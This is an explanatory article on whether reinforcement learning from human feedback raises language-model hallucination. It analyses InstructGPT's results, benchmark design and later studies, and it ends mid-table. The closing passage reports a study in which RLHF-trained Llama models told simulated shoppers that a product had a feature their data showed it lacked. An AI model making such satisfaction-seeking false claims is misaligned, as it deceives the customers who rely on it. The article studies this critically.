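# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models hallucinate more?

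## RLHF, hallucination and how a change in factuality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, and developers of later chatbots built on it.

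A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that its source material does not support. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF makes this more frequent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that InstructGPT made up facts less often than its predecessor, GPT-3. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) starts from the premise that RLHF degrades factuality, citing work from 2024. Both could be right, because the answer depends on what counts as an error and which earlier model is used for comparison.

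### One question through the pipeline

Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? The answer is Michio Sugeno, and few people could give it without looking it up. Suppose that someone puts this question to a model at each stage of Ouyang and colleagues' procedure. (The replies to it below are invented.)

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. It continues the question as if it were the opening of a document. It may add a name, right or wrong, or another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the overview for a course on RLHF, gives an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.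 Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave two sentences about Bush and stopped.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and developers train the base model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. A labeller given the award question might look up the answer and write one sentence naming Sugeno. Training makes those words more probable after that question. Over thousands of examples, the model also learns to normally reply to any question with a direct answer.

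Next the labellers judge answers the model has written. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. For the award question, the candidates might include the bare name "Michio Sugeno", a fluent paragraph that names a different engineer and describes his achievements, and "I don't know". A labeller who checks will rank Sugeno first, but one in a hurry may well prefer the paragraph. Either way, the training data contain only the order of the answers, without the reason for it.

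A reward model turns those choices into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, and its training minimises the following loss, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the labeller preferred (w for winner), y_l the answer that lost, and r(x, y) the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the winner's score minus the loser's, it gives the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer y_w. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, this probability is about 0.73 and the loss, which uses the natural logarithm, is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the labellers' order. Because truth affects the loss only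 through the labeller's choice, training raises the score of the correct answer if the labeller chose Sugeno, but the same arithmetic raises the score of the wrong name if the labeller chose the paragraph containing it.

In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. PPO maximises, on average over prompts and answers, the reward minus a penalty for change:

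r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model, a fixed reference, assigns to the same answer. The logarithm of π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x), averaged over answers from the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from the SFT model. The weight β sets how much this movement reduces the reward. Suppose the SFT model would write the wrong-name paragraph 2% of the time and the model in training writes it 40% of the time. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the reward for each such answer falls by 0.3 points. The reduction would be the same for a true answer that had become more probable by the same factor.

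Two details matter for factuality. As Lambert notes, RLHF rewards the response as a whole, so an answer with nine true statements and one false one gets a single score. Ouyang and colleagues also experimented with adding a term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for keeping ordinary pretraining text probable. In their paper, "InstructGPT" means the version with this term unless they state otherwise.

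Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response y_w relative to the rejected response y_l, with both measured against the reference model. DPO is derived from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, so a labeller's mistaken choice pushes the model in the same direction as it would with a separate reward model.

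The training method has kept changing. In Lambert's chronology, DPO was the dominant method for openly released models in 2024, reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can verify followed in 2025, and by 2026 attention had moved to agents and multi-turn conversations. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models. A result about the 2022 method therefore may not hold for a current chatbot, even if people still call its training RLHF.

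### What counts as a hallucination

Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" narrowly, to mean making up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what the supplied text contains. A reader can check such an answer against that text alone. The wrong name for the Rosenblatt Award is a false claim about the world, and catching it requires an outside source.

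A response can contain one of the two kinds of error without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the document places them and answers "Paris", it names the right city but departs from its source. A faithful summary of the same document would repeat a falsehood without inventing anything.

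Studies define hallucination differently, so it helps to check which definition each one uses. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes "faithfulness" hallucination, which departs from the input, from "factuality" hallucination, which departs from known facts. Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factual error, and count output as hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games host. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, and then the best they can do is count false claims.

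Neither sort of error amounts to a lie. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so proving one requires establishing what the speaker believes. Ouyang and colleagues considered measuring honesty, but they had no way to infer a large model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements are true. If a model names the wrong engineer because nothing in its weights links the award to Sugeno, it has fabricated the answer. If its internal states did encode that link, and training had taught it to output a more pleasing name, "lie" would start to seem like the right word. The text would be identical in both cases, so a test that grades only the text cannot distinguish them.

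Poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is another distinct fault. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one that is right on 75% of the questions for which it states 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and checking whether the answers that recurred most were right most often. A perfectly calibrated model can make many more errors than an overconfident one. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 80% of the time and always claims certainty is overconfident.

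### TruthfulQA, FActScore and SimpleQA

Much of the evidence on RLHF and factuality rests on a few benchmarks, which reward different behaviour.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model produces because such answers are likely in its training text. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. For this reason they also graded whether answers were informative. Their best GPT-3 run was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

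TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it is of little use for measuring how a model handles obscure facts, such as the winner of an engineering award, where it has to guess or abstain. The benchmark is also biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. This selection lowers the baseline in any study that uses GPT-3 as its "before" model.

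The multiple-choice version has worse problems. Bang and colleagues used a large Llama 3.1 model to examine the common variant that takes the highest-probability option as the model's answer. More than 200 of the answers it marked wrong, about a quarter of the test set, could have been factually correct. One explanation they offer is that an option may get the highest probability because its tone resembles the model's usual style. Preference training changes style, so part of the change in a model's score after training could be unrelated to factuality. They also found mistaken reference answers and report that the test has leaked into training data.

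For long answers, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a measure of factual precision. They ask a model for a person's biography, split it into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against Wikipedia. The score of a single answer is

(number of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports) / (number of atomic facts in the answer)

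and the model's score is the average over the prompts that it did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58% in their human evaluation, after declining about 14% of the prompts. Those refusals simply drop out of the average. So does any concern for how much the model wrote: one safe sentence can beat a full page. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score.

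What counts as "supported" is also less fixed than the formula implies. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, a later, related metric that checks claims by web search and counts true but irrelevant claims as supported. When they filtered those claims out, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the score by about twenty points. Scores of this type are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within one set-up.

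SimpleQA, from Wei and colleagues, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, including the Rosenblatt question. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share correct among those attempted, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. Because abstentions are counted separately, a reader can tell whether a model made fewer errors by answering more questions correctly or by attempting fewer.

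SimpleQA is limited by its short format. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to the same factual questions asked alone and within longer requests, and found systematic mismatches. A model may give Einstein's date of birth when asked only for that, but fail to give the same date in an account of his life. SimpleQA also contains labelling errors, which Wei and colleagues estimated at around 3%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong labels, redundant questions and topical bias, and introduced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions to address them.

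### Two invented examples

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. After preference training, it gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all 100 | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong, of all 100 | 40% | 15% |
| Right, of those attempted | 60% | 79% |
| F-score as in SimpleQA | 60% | 65% |
| Truthful by TruthfulQA's rule | 60% | 85% |

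Accuracy and errors both fell. Someone who reports only the top row will conclude that training damaged factuality, but every other row supports the opposite conclusion. If the model had declined 30 questions at random, we would expect it to get about 42 right and 28 wrong. It did better than that, so it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong one. Training then changes the invented model's score from 60 − 40p to 55 − 15p, which is a gain whenever p exceeds 0.2. That means training helps if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

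A model can score well on a factuality measure and still give more wrong answers than it did before training. Amatya and colleagues tested FactGRPO, which follows supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewards supported claims, on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The starting model answered 3.4% correctly and declined 81.2%. The trained model answered 5.2% correctly and declined 41.4%, and it had the best F-score of any model in the comparison. By subtraction, its wrong answers rose from 15.4% of all questions to 53.4%.

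In the second invented example, a model answers a request with 10 claims before training, 2 of them false. After training, it writes 25 claims, 5 of them false. Precision is 80% both times, so a FActScore-style comparison would show no change, but the reader now sees 5 false claims instead of 2, and 20 true claims instead of 8.

Metrics that add a recall term can improve even when a model makes more false claims. Amatya and colleagues compute recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and set K at 20 for biographies. In the invented case, recall rises from 0.4 to 1 and the harmonic mean of precision and recall rises from 0.53 to 0.89, while the number of false claims more than doubles. There is a similar pattern in Min and colleagues' data for Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two chat models built on the same base model. Both had a precision of roughly 40%, but Alpaca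 wrote about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46, which works out to about 10 unsupported facts per biography for Alpaca and 27 for Vicuna.

### Which earlier model is the baseline

A claim that RLHF raised or lowered the rate of fabrication needs a "before" model. Ouyang and colleagues used three.

The most obvious candidate is the base model, in their case GPT-3. But it differs from the finished model in everything that came after pretraining: the example answers, the question-and-answer format, the change in length and the preference comparisons. A base model may also fail to answer at all, for example by continuing a question with more questions. An increase in false claims may then show only that the later model has begun to answer.

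Prompting the base model removes part of that difference. Ouyang and colleagues put a prefix before each instruction to make GPT-3 follow instructions without changing its weights. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they kept the one that scored highest on the reward model. This baseline shows how much a better prompt alone can improve the output. But it was not trained on the labellers' example answers, so a gap between it and the RLHF model could come from training on those answers or from training on preferences.

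Only the SFT model isolates preference training, because the last stage starts from its weights. The two models share the same pretraining and the same demonstrations, and what sets them apart is the comparisons and the optimisation that uses them. Amatya and colleagues' results show how badly one can go wrong without this control. Two of the five methods they tested, FactGRPO and another called FAITH, lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA relative to the starting model. It would be natural to blame the reinforcement learning. Yet when they scored the supervised stages separately, the step that followed moved accuracy by at most 0.7 points on either short-answer test, so nearly all of the loss had already happened during supervised fine-tuning. (Their starting model, which they call "base", was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, itself already tuned to follow instructions.)

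In the InstructGPT paper, even the SFT baseline was influenced somewhat by labellers' preferences, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. The default InstructGPT model differs from that baseline in its pretraining term as well as its preference training. The closest thing to a controlled comparison in their data is between the SFT model and the PPO model trained without that term.

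## The InstructGPT comparison and its two readings

Both sides of the dispute can cite the same bar chart in the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers whether models' answers contained made-up information. They reported that on closed-domain tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's answers did, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. With GPT-3 as the baseline, RLHF roughly halved hallucination. But the chart also shows a lower rate for the SFT model than for InstructGPT, and since 2023 some readers have taken this as evidence that RLHF made hallucination worse.

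### The bars

The prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models in its Playground, a web interface, and none of these customers had contributed training data. A labeller gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. One question was whether the answer contained a hallucination, so an answer with one invented detail was marked the same as an answer with ten.

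The chart has five bars: GPT-3, GPT-3 with the instruction-following prefix, SFT, PPO without the pretraining term, and PPO with it (the default InstructGPT). Its axis is marked only at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, too coarse for exact readings. In January 2022 OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models, gave figures for three of the five:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
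|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The post's 17% for InstructGPT doesn't match the paper's 21%. One figure may be for PPO with the pretraining term and the other for PPO without it, but that is a guess. By either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated between two and three times as often as the SFT model. The second row complicates the comparison because the SFT model has the worst TruthfulQA score despite having the lowest hallucination rate.

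GPT-3's 41% hallucination rate is partly due to GPT-3 not doing the task. Ouyang and colleagues print a sample in which the prompt supplies a news passage on unemployment and asks for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist who does not appear in the passage. InstructGPT wrote the two bullet points, but one wrongly stated that recent job gains had been greater than in prior months, when the passage says they had slowed. Some of the fall from 41% must therefore come from learning to do the task. OpenAI's post gives no figure for GPT-3 with the prefix, which would be a fairer baseline.

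### Testing the second reading

Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss the gap between SFT and InstructGPT. Wherever they mention hallucination in the text or the chart's caption, they compare their models with GPT-3. The caption refers readers to an appendix section for results by model size, but that section is about reward models. The results are in a figure in the next section, with one sentence of introduction and no interpretation.

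The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals but not the number of answers behind each one. For independent samples, about 100 answers per model would be enough to distinguish 7.8% from 17.2% at that level. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and labellers classed 11.8% of test prompts as closed-domain, so there were probably a few hundred closed-domain prompts available. However, the researchers had to pool the three model sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) because they had too little data, and answers from three models to the same prompt are not fully independent. Pooling also means the headline rates cannot show whether the gap holds for the largest model, which matters most for later chatbots.

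Answer length is a more serious problem because, with a yes/no label, a longer answer has more chances to fail. Suppose each sentence has a 4% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others. Two-sentence answers would then fail 7.8% of the time and five-sentence answers 18.5%, which is close to the observed gap even though the error rate per sentence is the same.

The SFT model may have written less, because about nine-tenths of the demonstrations answered prompts that labellers had written themselves, and half of those answers were 18 tokens or shorter. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have produced "very short or degenerate responses" on a test of toxic language, where it was the least toxic of their models and also the least preferred. They do not discuss this possibility for hallucination. They report the lengths of prompts and demonstrations but not of the models'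 answers, so readers cannot correct for answer length from the paper.

One of their samples shows how extra length and extra helpfulness can bring in inventions. The prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini that gives no quantities except half a cup of cheese. The labeller's demonstration simply names nine ingredients. InstructGPT's list specifies eight zucchini, a pound of beef, eight ounces of mushrooms and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. A person going to the shop might well prefer the second list, yet by the closed-domain rule almost every amount in it is made up. (Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt from a set of 15 and do not say how labellers marked the answer.)

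The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because PPO did not start from the SFT model in the chart. That model had passed over the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO's starting model had passed over them only twice, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. So the two models in the chart differ in how long they imitated the labellers, as well as in preference training. Sixteen passes would probably make a model's answers more like the labellers', which were short and kept to the source. The hallucination rate of PPO's starting model is missing.

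The second reading is therefore right about the bars, because InstructGPT gave more answers with at least one invention than the SFT baseline did. We can't tell from the data whether preference training made it invent more per claim or just made it write more. The result still fits poorly with the view of John Schulman, one of the paper's co-authors, who argued in 2023 that supervised fine-tuning causes hallucination and reinforcement learning can reduce it.

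### What the labellers had to reward

The instructions to labellers may also help explain the gap. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned priorities that differed from those used to test InstructGPT. The hallucination label also played no direct part in the reward, so a made-up quantity in a shopping list counted against the model only if it moved the answer down the ranking.

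It evidently did not lower such answers' rankings enough to outweigh their other merits. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time, even in evaluations where truthfulness was supposed to come first. The final instructions allowed for this by telling labellers to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

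Those final instructions defined truthfulness fairly strictly. A summary should not add details absent from its source, and an answer should not make clearly false claims about the world. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear."

Labellers were also instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Labellers left to their own taste often favour confident answers, so whether their ratings make a model hedge more or less probably depends on their instructions.

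A hedged answer can still contain fabrications. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that no hard scientific evidence supports any of these theories. Despite the caveat, the experts were invented. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such replies to a shortage of false-premise questions in the training set. This answer would not count towards InstructGPT's 21% hallucination rate, which covers only closed-domain tasks.

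### TruthfulQA points the other way

The paper relies on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to test claims about the world. Human graders rated the InstructGPT models' answers as both truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3's, and the difference was statistically significant. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On the questions that Lin and colleagues had not selected to be hard for GPT-3, the gain was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

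The preprint's introduction makes the stronger claim that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version. In both versions, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who co-wrote the benchmark, for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the PPO models' gains. That scoring used models trained to judge whether an answer was true and informative.

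The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. With this prompt, the PPO models tended to be truthful and uninformative instead of confidently wrong, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The automatic scores suggest how much the prompt mattered. The table below shows two shares of the answers from the 175-billion-parameter models, calculated from these scores by subtraction. The remaining answers were both truthful and informative.

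| Model | False, ordinary prompt | Truthful but uninformative, ordinary prompt | False, "no comment" allowed | Truthful but uninformative, "no comment" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 72% | 3% | 56% | 20% |
| SFT | 49% | 24% | 15% | 65% |
| PPO | 25% | 0% | 6% | 36% |
| InstructGPT | 29% | 2% | 39% | 30% |

With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the SFT model, but it gave more than twice as many when both were allowed to abstain. Even without that permission, a quarter of the SFT model's answers were truthful but uninformative, which fits the suspicion that it avoided errors partly by making fewer definite claims.

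PPO without the pretraining term did better than SFT under both prompts. When abstention was allowed, it was also more truthful than SFT at the two smaller sizes, while InstructGPT was less truthful than SFT at all three. This suggests that the pretraining term accounts for some of InstructGPT's false answers. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviours more likely if the data contain them. If something similar happened on closed-domain tasks, part of the gap on the hallucination chart would have little to do with people's preferences. The evidence is weak, however, because these are the automatic scores that overrated the PPO models, and human grading might narrow or remove PPO's lead over SFT.

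### How the qualifications dropped out

OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models "make up facts less often" than GPT-3, without restricting this favourable claim to closed-domain tasks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* went further, describing hallucination as writing untrue statements and attributing to OpenAI the claim that labellers preferred InstructGPT specifically because it wrote fewer of them. The InstructGPT paper does not establish that cause, and its SFT comparison counts against it, because labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model even though the SFT model hallucinated less.

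People have shortened the unfavourable claim in much the same way. "InstructGPT hallucinated more than one SFT baseline on closed-domain tasks" became "RLHF makes hallucination worse", which leaves out both the baseline and the type of task. Readers who see only the short version would not guess that the same models hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3. However, Amatya and colleagues cite later research for the general claim, so it no longer rests on this chart alone.

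## Later studies of accuracy before and after preference training

The InstructGPT models differed in more than their preference training, so comparing them could not isolate its effect. Researchers can isolate this effect better by running every training stage themselves on published data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this with four models and reported that truthfulness fell by 25% on average. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained on preferences from the same dataset and tested on the same benchmark, but found that scores rose.

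### A 25% fall, most of it before the preference stage

Li and colleagues trained four base models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their preference data came from HH ("helpfulness and harmlessness"), a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two answers written by a language model. They used about 100,000 of these pairs for every stage of training. They first used SFT to train each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. This avoids the mismatch in the InstructGPT chart, where PPO did not start from the SFT model shown.

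The study measured truthfulness with the 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form. The model saw four or five options and had to repeat the correct one, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

The 25% fall in truthfulness is almost certainly relative. Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement in recognising unethical actions, where the error rate fell from 56.8% before training to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The average drop is 17.5 points, which is 31% of 56.8. They also report a 150% rise in stereotypical bias, which must be relative because the score cannot exceed 1. If the truthfulness figure is relative too, a model that started at 40% accuracy would end at 30%. Their chart caption describes the decrease in truthfulness as slight.

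The separate effects of PPO and DPO are harder to determine because the chart shows each stage as a bar without a printed value. Li and colleagues write that SFT contributed most of the fall, and their summary table marks SFT, PPO and DPO as each clearly harmful to truthfulness. Preference training after SFT therefore accounts for less than half of the fall, and possibly very little of it. The error bars come from repeated runs with almost no randomness in generation, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only 817 questions, which is about 3 percentage points either way for a score near 35%.

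SFT in this pipeline already trains the model to imitate answers that people preferred in comparisons. But another language model wrote those answers as chat replies, and nobody selected them for accuracy. A model that learns to imitate them could easily get worse at picking facts from a list.

Li and colleagues also tried to trace the fall to particular training data. Their method estimates how much the loss on the model's test answers would change if one training example counted for more. They average these estimates over the training set, after dividing each by the largest one, to get a contribution score between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the training examples on the whole pushed the model in the direction in which it actually moved. The scores for truthfulness were:

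| Stage | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| PPO | −0.017 | 0.036 |
| DPO | 0.025 | −0.018 |

Li and colleagues argue that such scores support the method because they agree with the benchmark results. For truthfulness, they agree only loosely. Two of the four preference-stage scores are negative, although Li and colleagues report that these stages lowered accuracy, and on Pythia-6.9B DPO scores higher than SFT, which supposedly did most of the harm. They explain that a small or negative average usually means that a few examples drove most of the change. That may be true, but a single extreme example also shrinks every other score in its stage, so the scores can't show how much of the 25% came from SFT, PPO or DPO. The PPO scores are even less direct because their calculation uses the reward model's loss.

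Their example of training data that harms truthfulness is more informative than the averages. A user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States. In one stored answer, the assistant says there is a lot of candy and asks what kind the user means. In the other, it says a trade association compiles the data but does not publish them. Neither answer names a product, so a model could learn little about candy sales from the pair, whichever answer the labeller preferred.

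The answer format could also have affected the results. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model was asked whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. It gave the number of the correct option followed by the wording of a wrong one, so its mark depends on whether the grader goes by the number or the wording. The base models repeated one of the options between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on size, but there is no matching figure for the trained models. If conversational training made them paraphrase more, some of the drop in accuracy could come from not following the format.

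### Same preferences, higher scores

Ivison and colleagues started with Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already been through SFT. They ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and PPO on five. They also tested two things that are often grouped together as "factuality". MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, measures knowledge. The version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers measures how often those answers are both truthful and informative.

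In the table below, "reduced" means a random subset of 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 52.0 | 32.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B, SFT | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| DPO on HH, all pairs | 54.7 | 65.6 |
| DPO on HH, reduced | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| PPO on HH, reduced | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 69.3 |
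| PPO on UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 71.5 |

After DPO on each of the 14 datasets, scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, stayed within a point of the SFT model's, while 12 of the datasets raised TruthfulQA scores, by up to 12.7 points. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training with existing public data is better at changing chat behaviour and style than at teaching new facts. When they switched to Llama 3 8B, DPO again raised TruthfulQA far more than MMLU, by 12.2 points (from 59.2 to 71.4) compared with 1.4.

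This is good evidence that preference training did not erase the model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because MMLU always lists the right answer among the options. A model could keep its score and still start making up publications when asked for a scientist's biography.

The rise in TruthfulQA scores also calls for some caution, because Ivison and colleagues used two trained classifiers to judge truth and informativeness, and automatic judges of this kind overrated InstructGPT's PPO models. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the rise. Ivison and colleagues used a release of UltraFeedback from which its curators had removed TruthfulQA prompts, and when they trained on 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone, the model scored 55.7, slightly below the SFT model.

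Preference training did not always raise the TruthfulQA score. DPO on 500,000 pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, brought it to 67.4. On the reduced set, DPO reached only 56.2, just under the SFT model, and PPO reached 54.2. Across the five datasets used to compare the algorithms, PPO was on average 2.5 points less truthful than DPO, although it did better overall. On Nectar, another synthetic dataset, the gap was 8 points.

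Much of the two studies' disagreement about HH comes from their different baselines. Li and colleagues compared the finished model with the base model, and SFT caused most of the drop in accuracy they found. Ivison and colleagues compared theirs with the SFT model. If they had used the base model, their gain on the full dataset would have been 33 points, 24 of them from SFT. So the studies disagree most about SFT, where the training data were different, and much less about the preference stage. The remaining disagreement could come from the tests, since picking a listed answer and writing one are different skills, or from the models, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

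Li and colleagues expected their result to extend to models above 7 billion parameters because earlier research had not found larger models inherently more trustworthy. Ivison and colleagues' results at 13 billion parameters do not support that expectation, but they cannot directly refute it because the test format was different.

### Wrong answers in place of avoidance

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published by Zhou, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, examines what happens when a model could have declined to answer, which neither of the earlier studies shows. It compares language models of different sizes and with different amounts of training. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, summarised the result for Science Media Centre Spain. He said that larger and more extensively trained models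 tend to do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simple ones, and that they tend to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question.

A model that avoids fewer questions can gain accuracy and still give more wrong answers, as happened with FactGRPO on SimpleQA. Whether those wrong answers matter depends partly on whether users catch them. Schellaert said in AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect results.

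The study is weaker evidence about RLHF specifically than those of Li and Ivison. Larger models also have different training histories, and "more instructable" can mean SFT, preference training or both. The finding describes how models changed over several years of development, and preference training is only one possible cause.

Some comparisons between OpenAI's older models also mislabel how the models were trained. Many people assumed that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI sold through its programming interface, was an RLHF model like the InstructGPT of the paper. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note to its January 2022 announcement that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method. The company later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that labellers had scored 7 out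 of 7. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

The text-davinci-002 method trains the model to imitate answers that labellers rated highly and leaves out the rest. A fabricated answer with a score of 2 is therefore absent from the data, whereas a reward model would learn to score it low and PPO would make it less probable. The method also does not push the model beyond its examples towards a higher reward. So if text-davinci-002 makes more things up than the original GPT-3, that counts against fine-tuning on highly rated answers, not against reinforcement learning.

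RLHF may still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. The top-rated answers used to train it came from a mixture of earlier models, and if some of those had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned to imitate their outputs. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 would give a better estimate of the effect of PPO, although other things may have changed between the two releases.

### Claims that ignore what the model was told

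*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect in any of these studies, which came from a simulated shop. Its central term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to its truth. The study tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' attributes. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest item in 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the table showed that the item had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the entry blank. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

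| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

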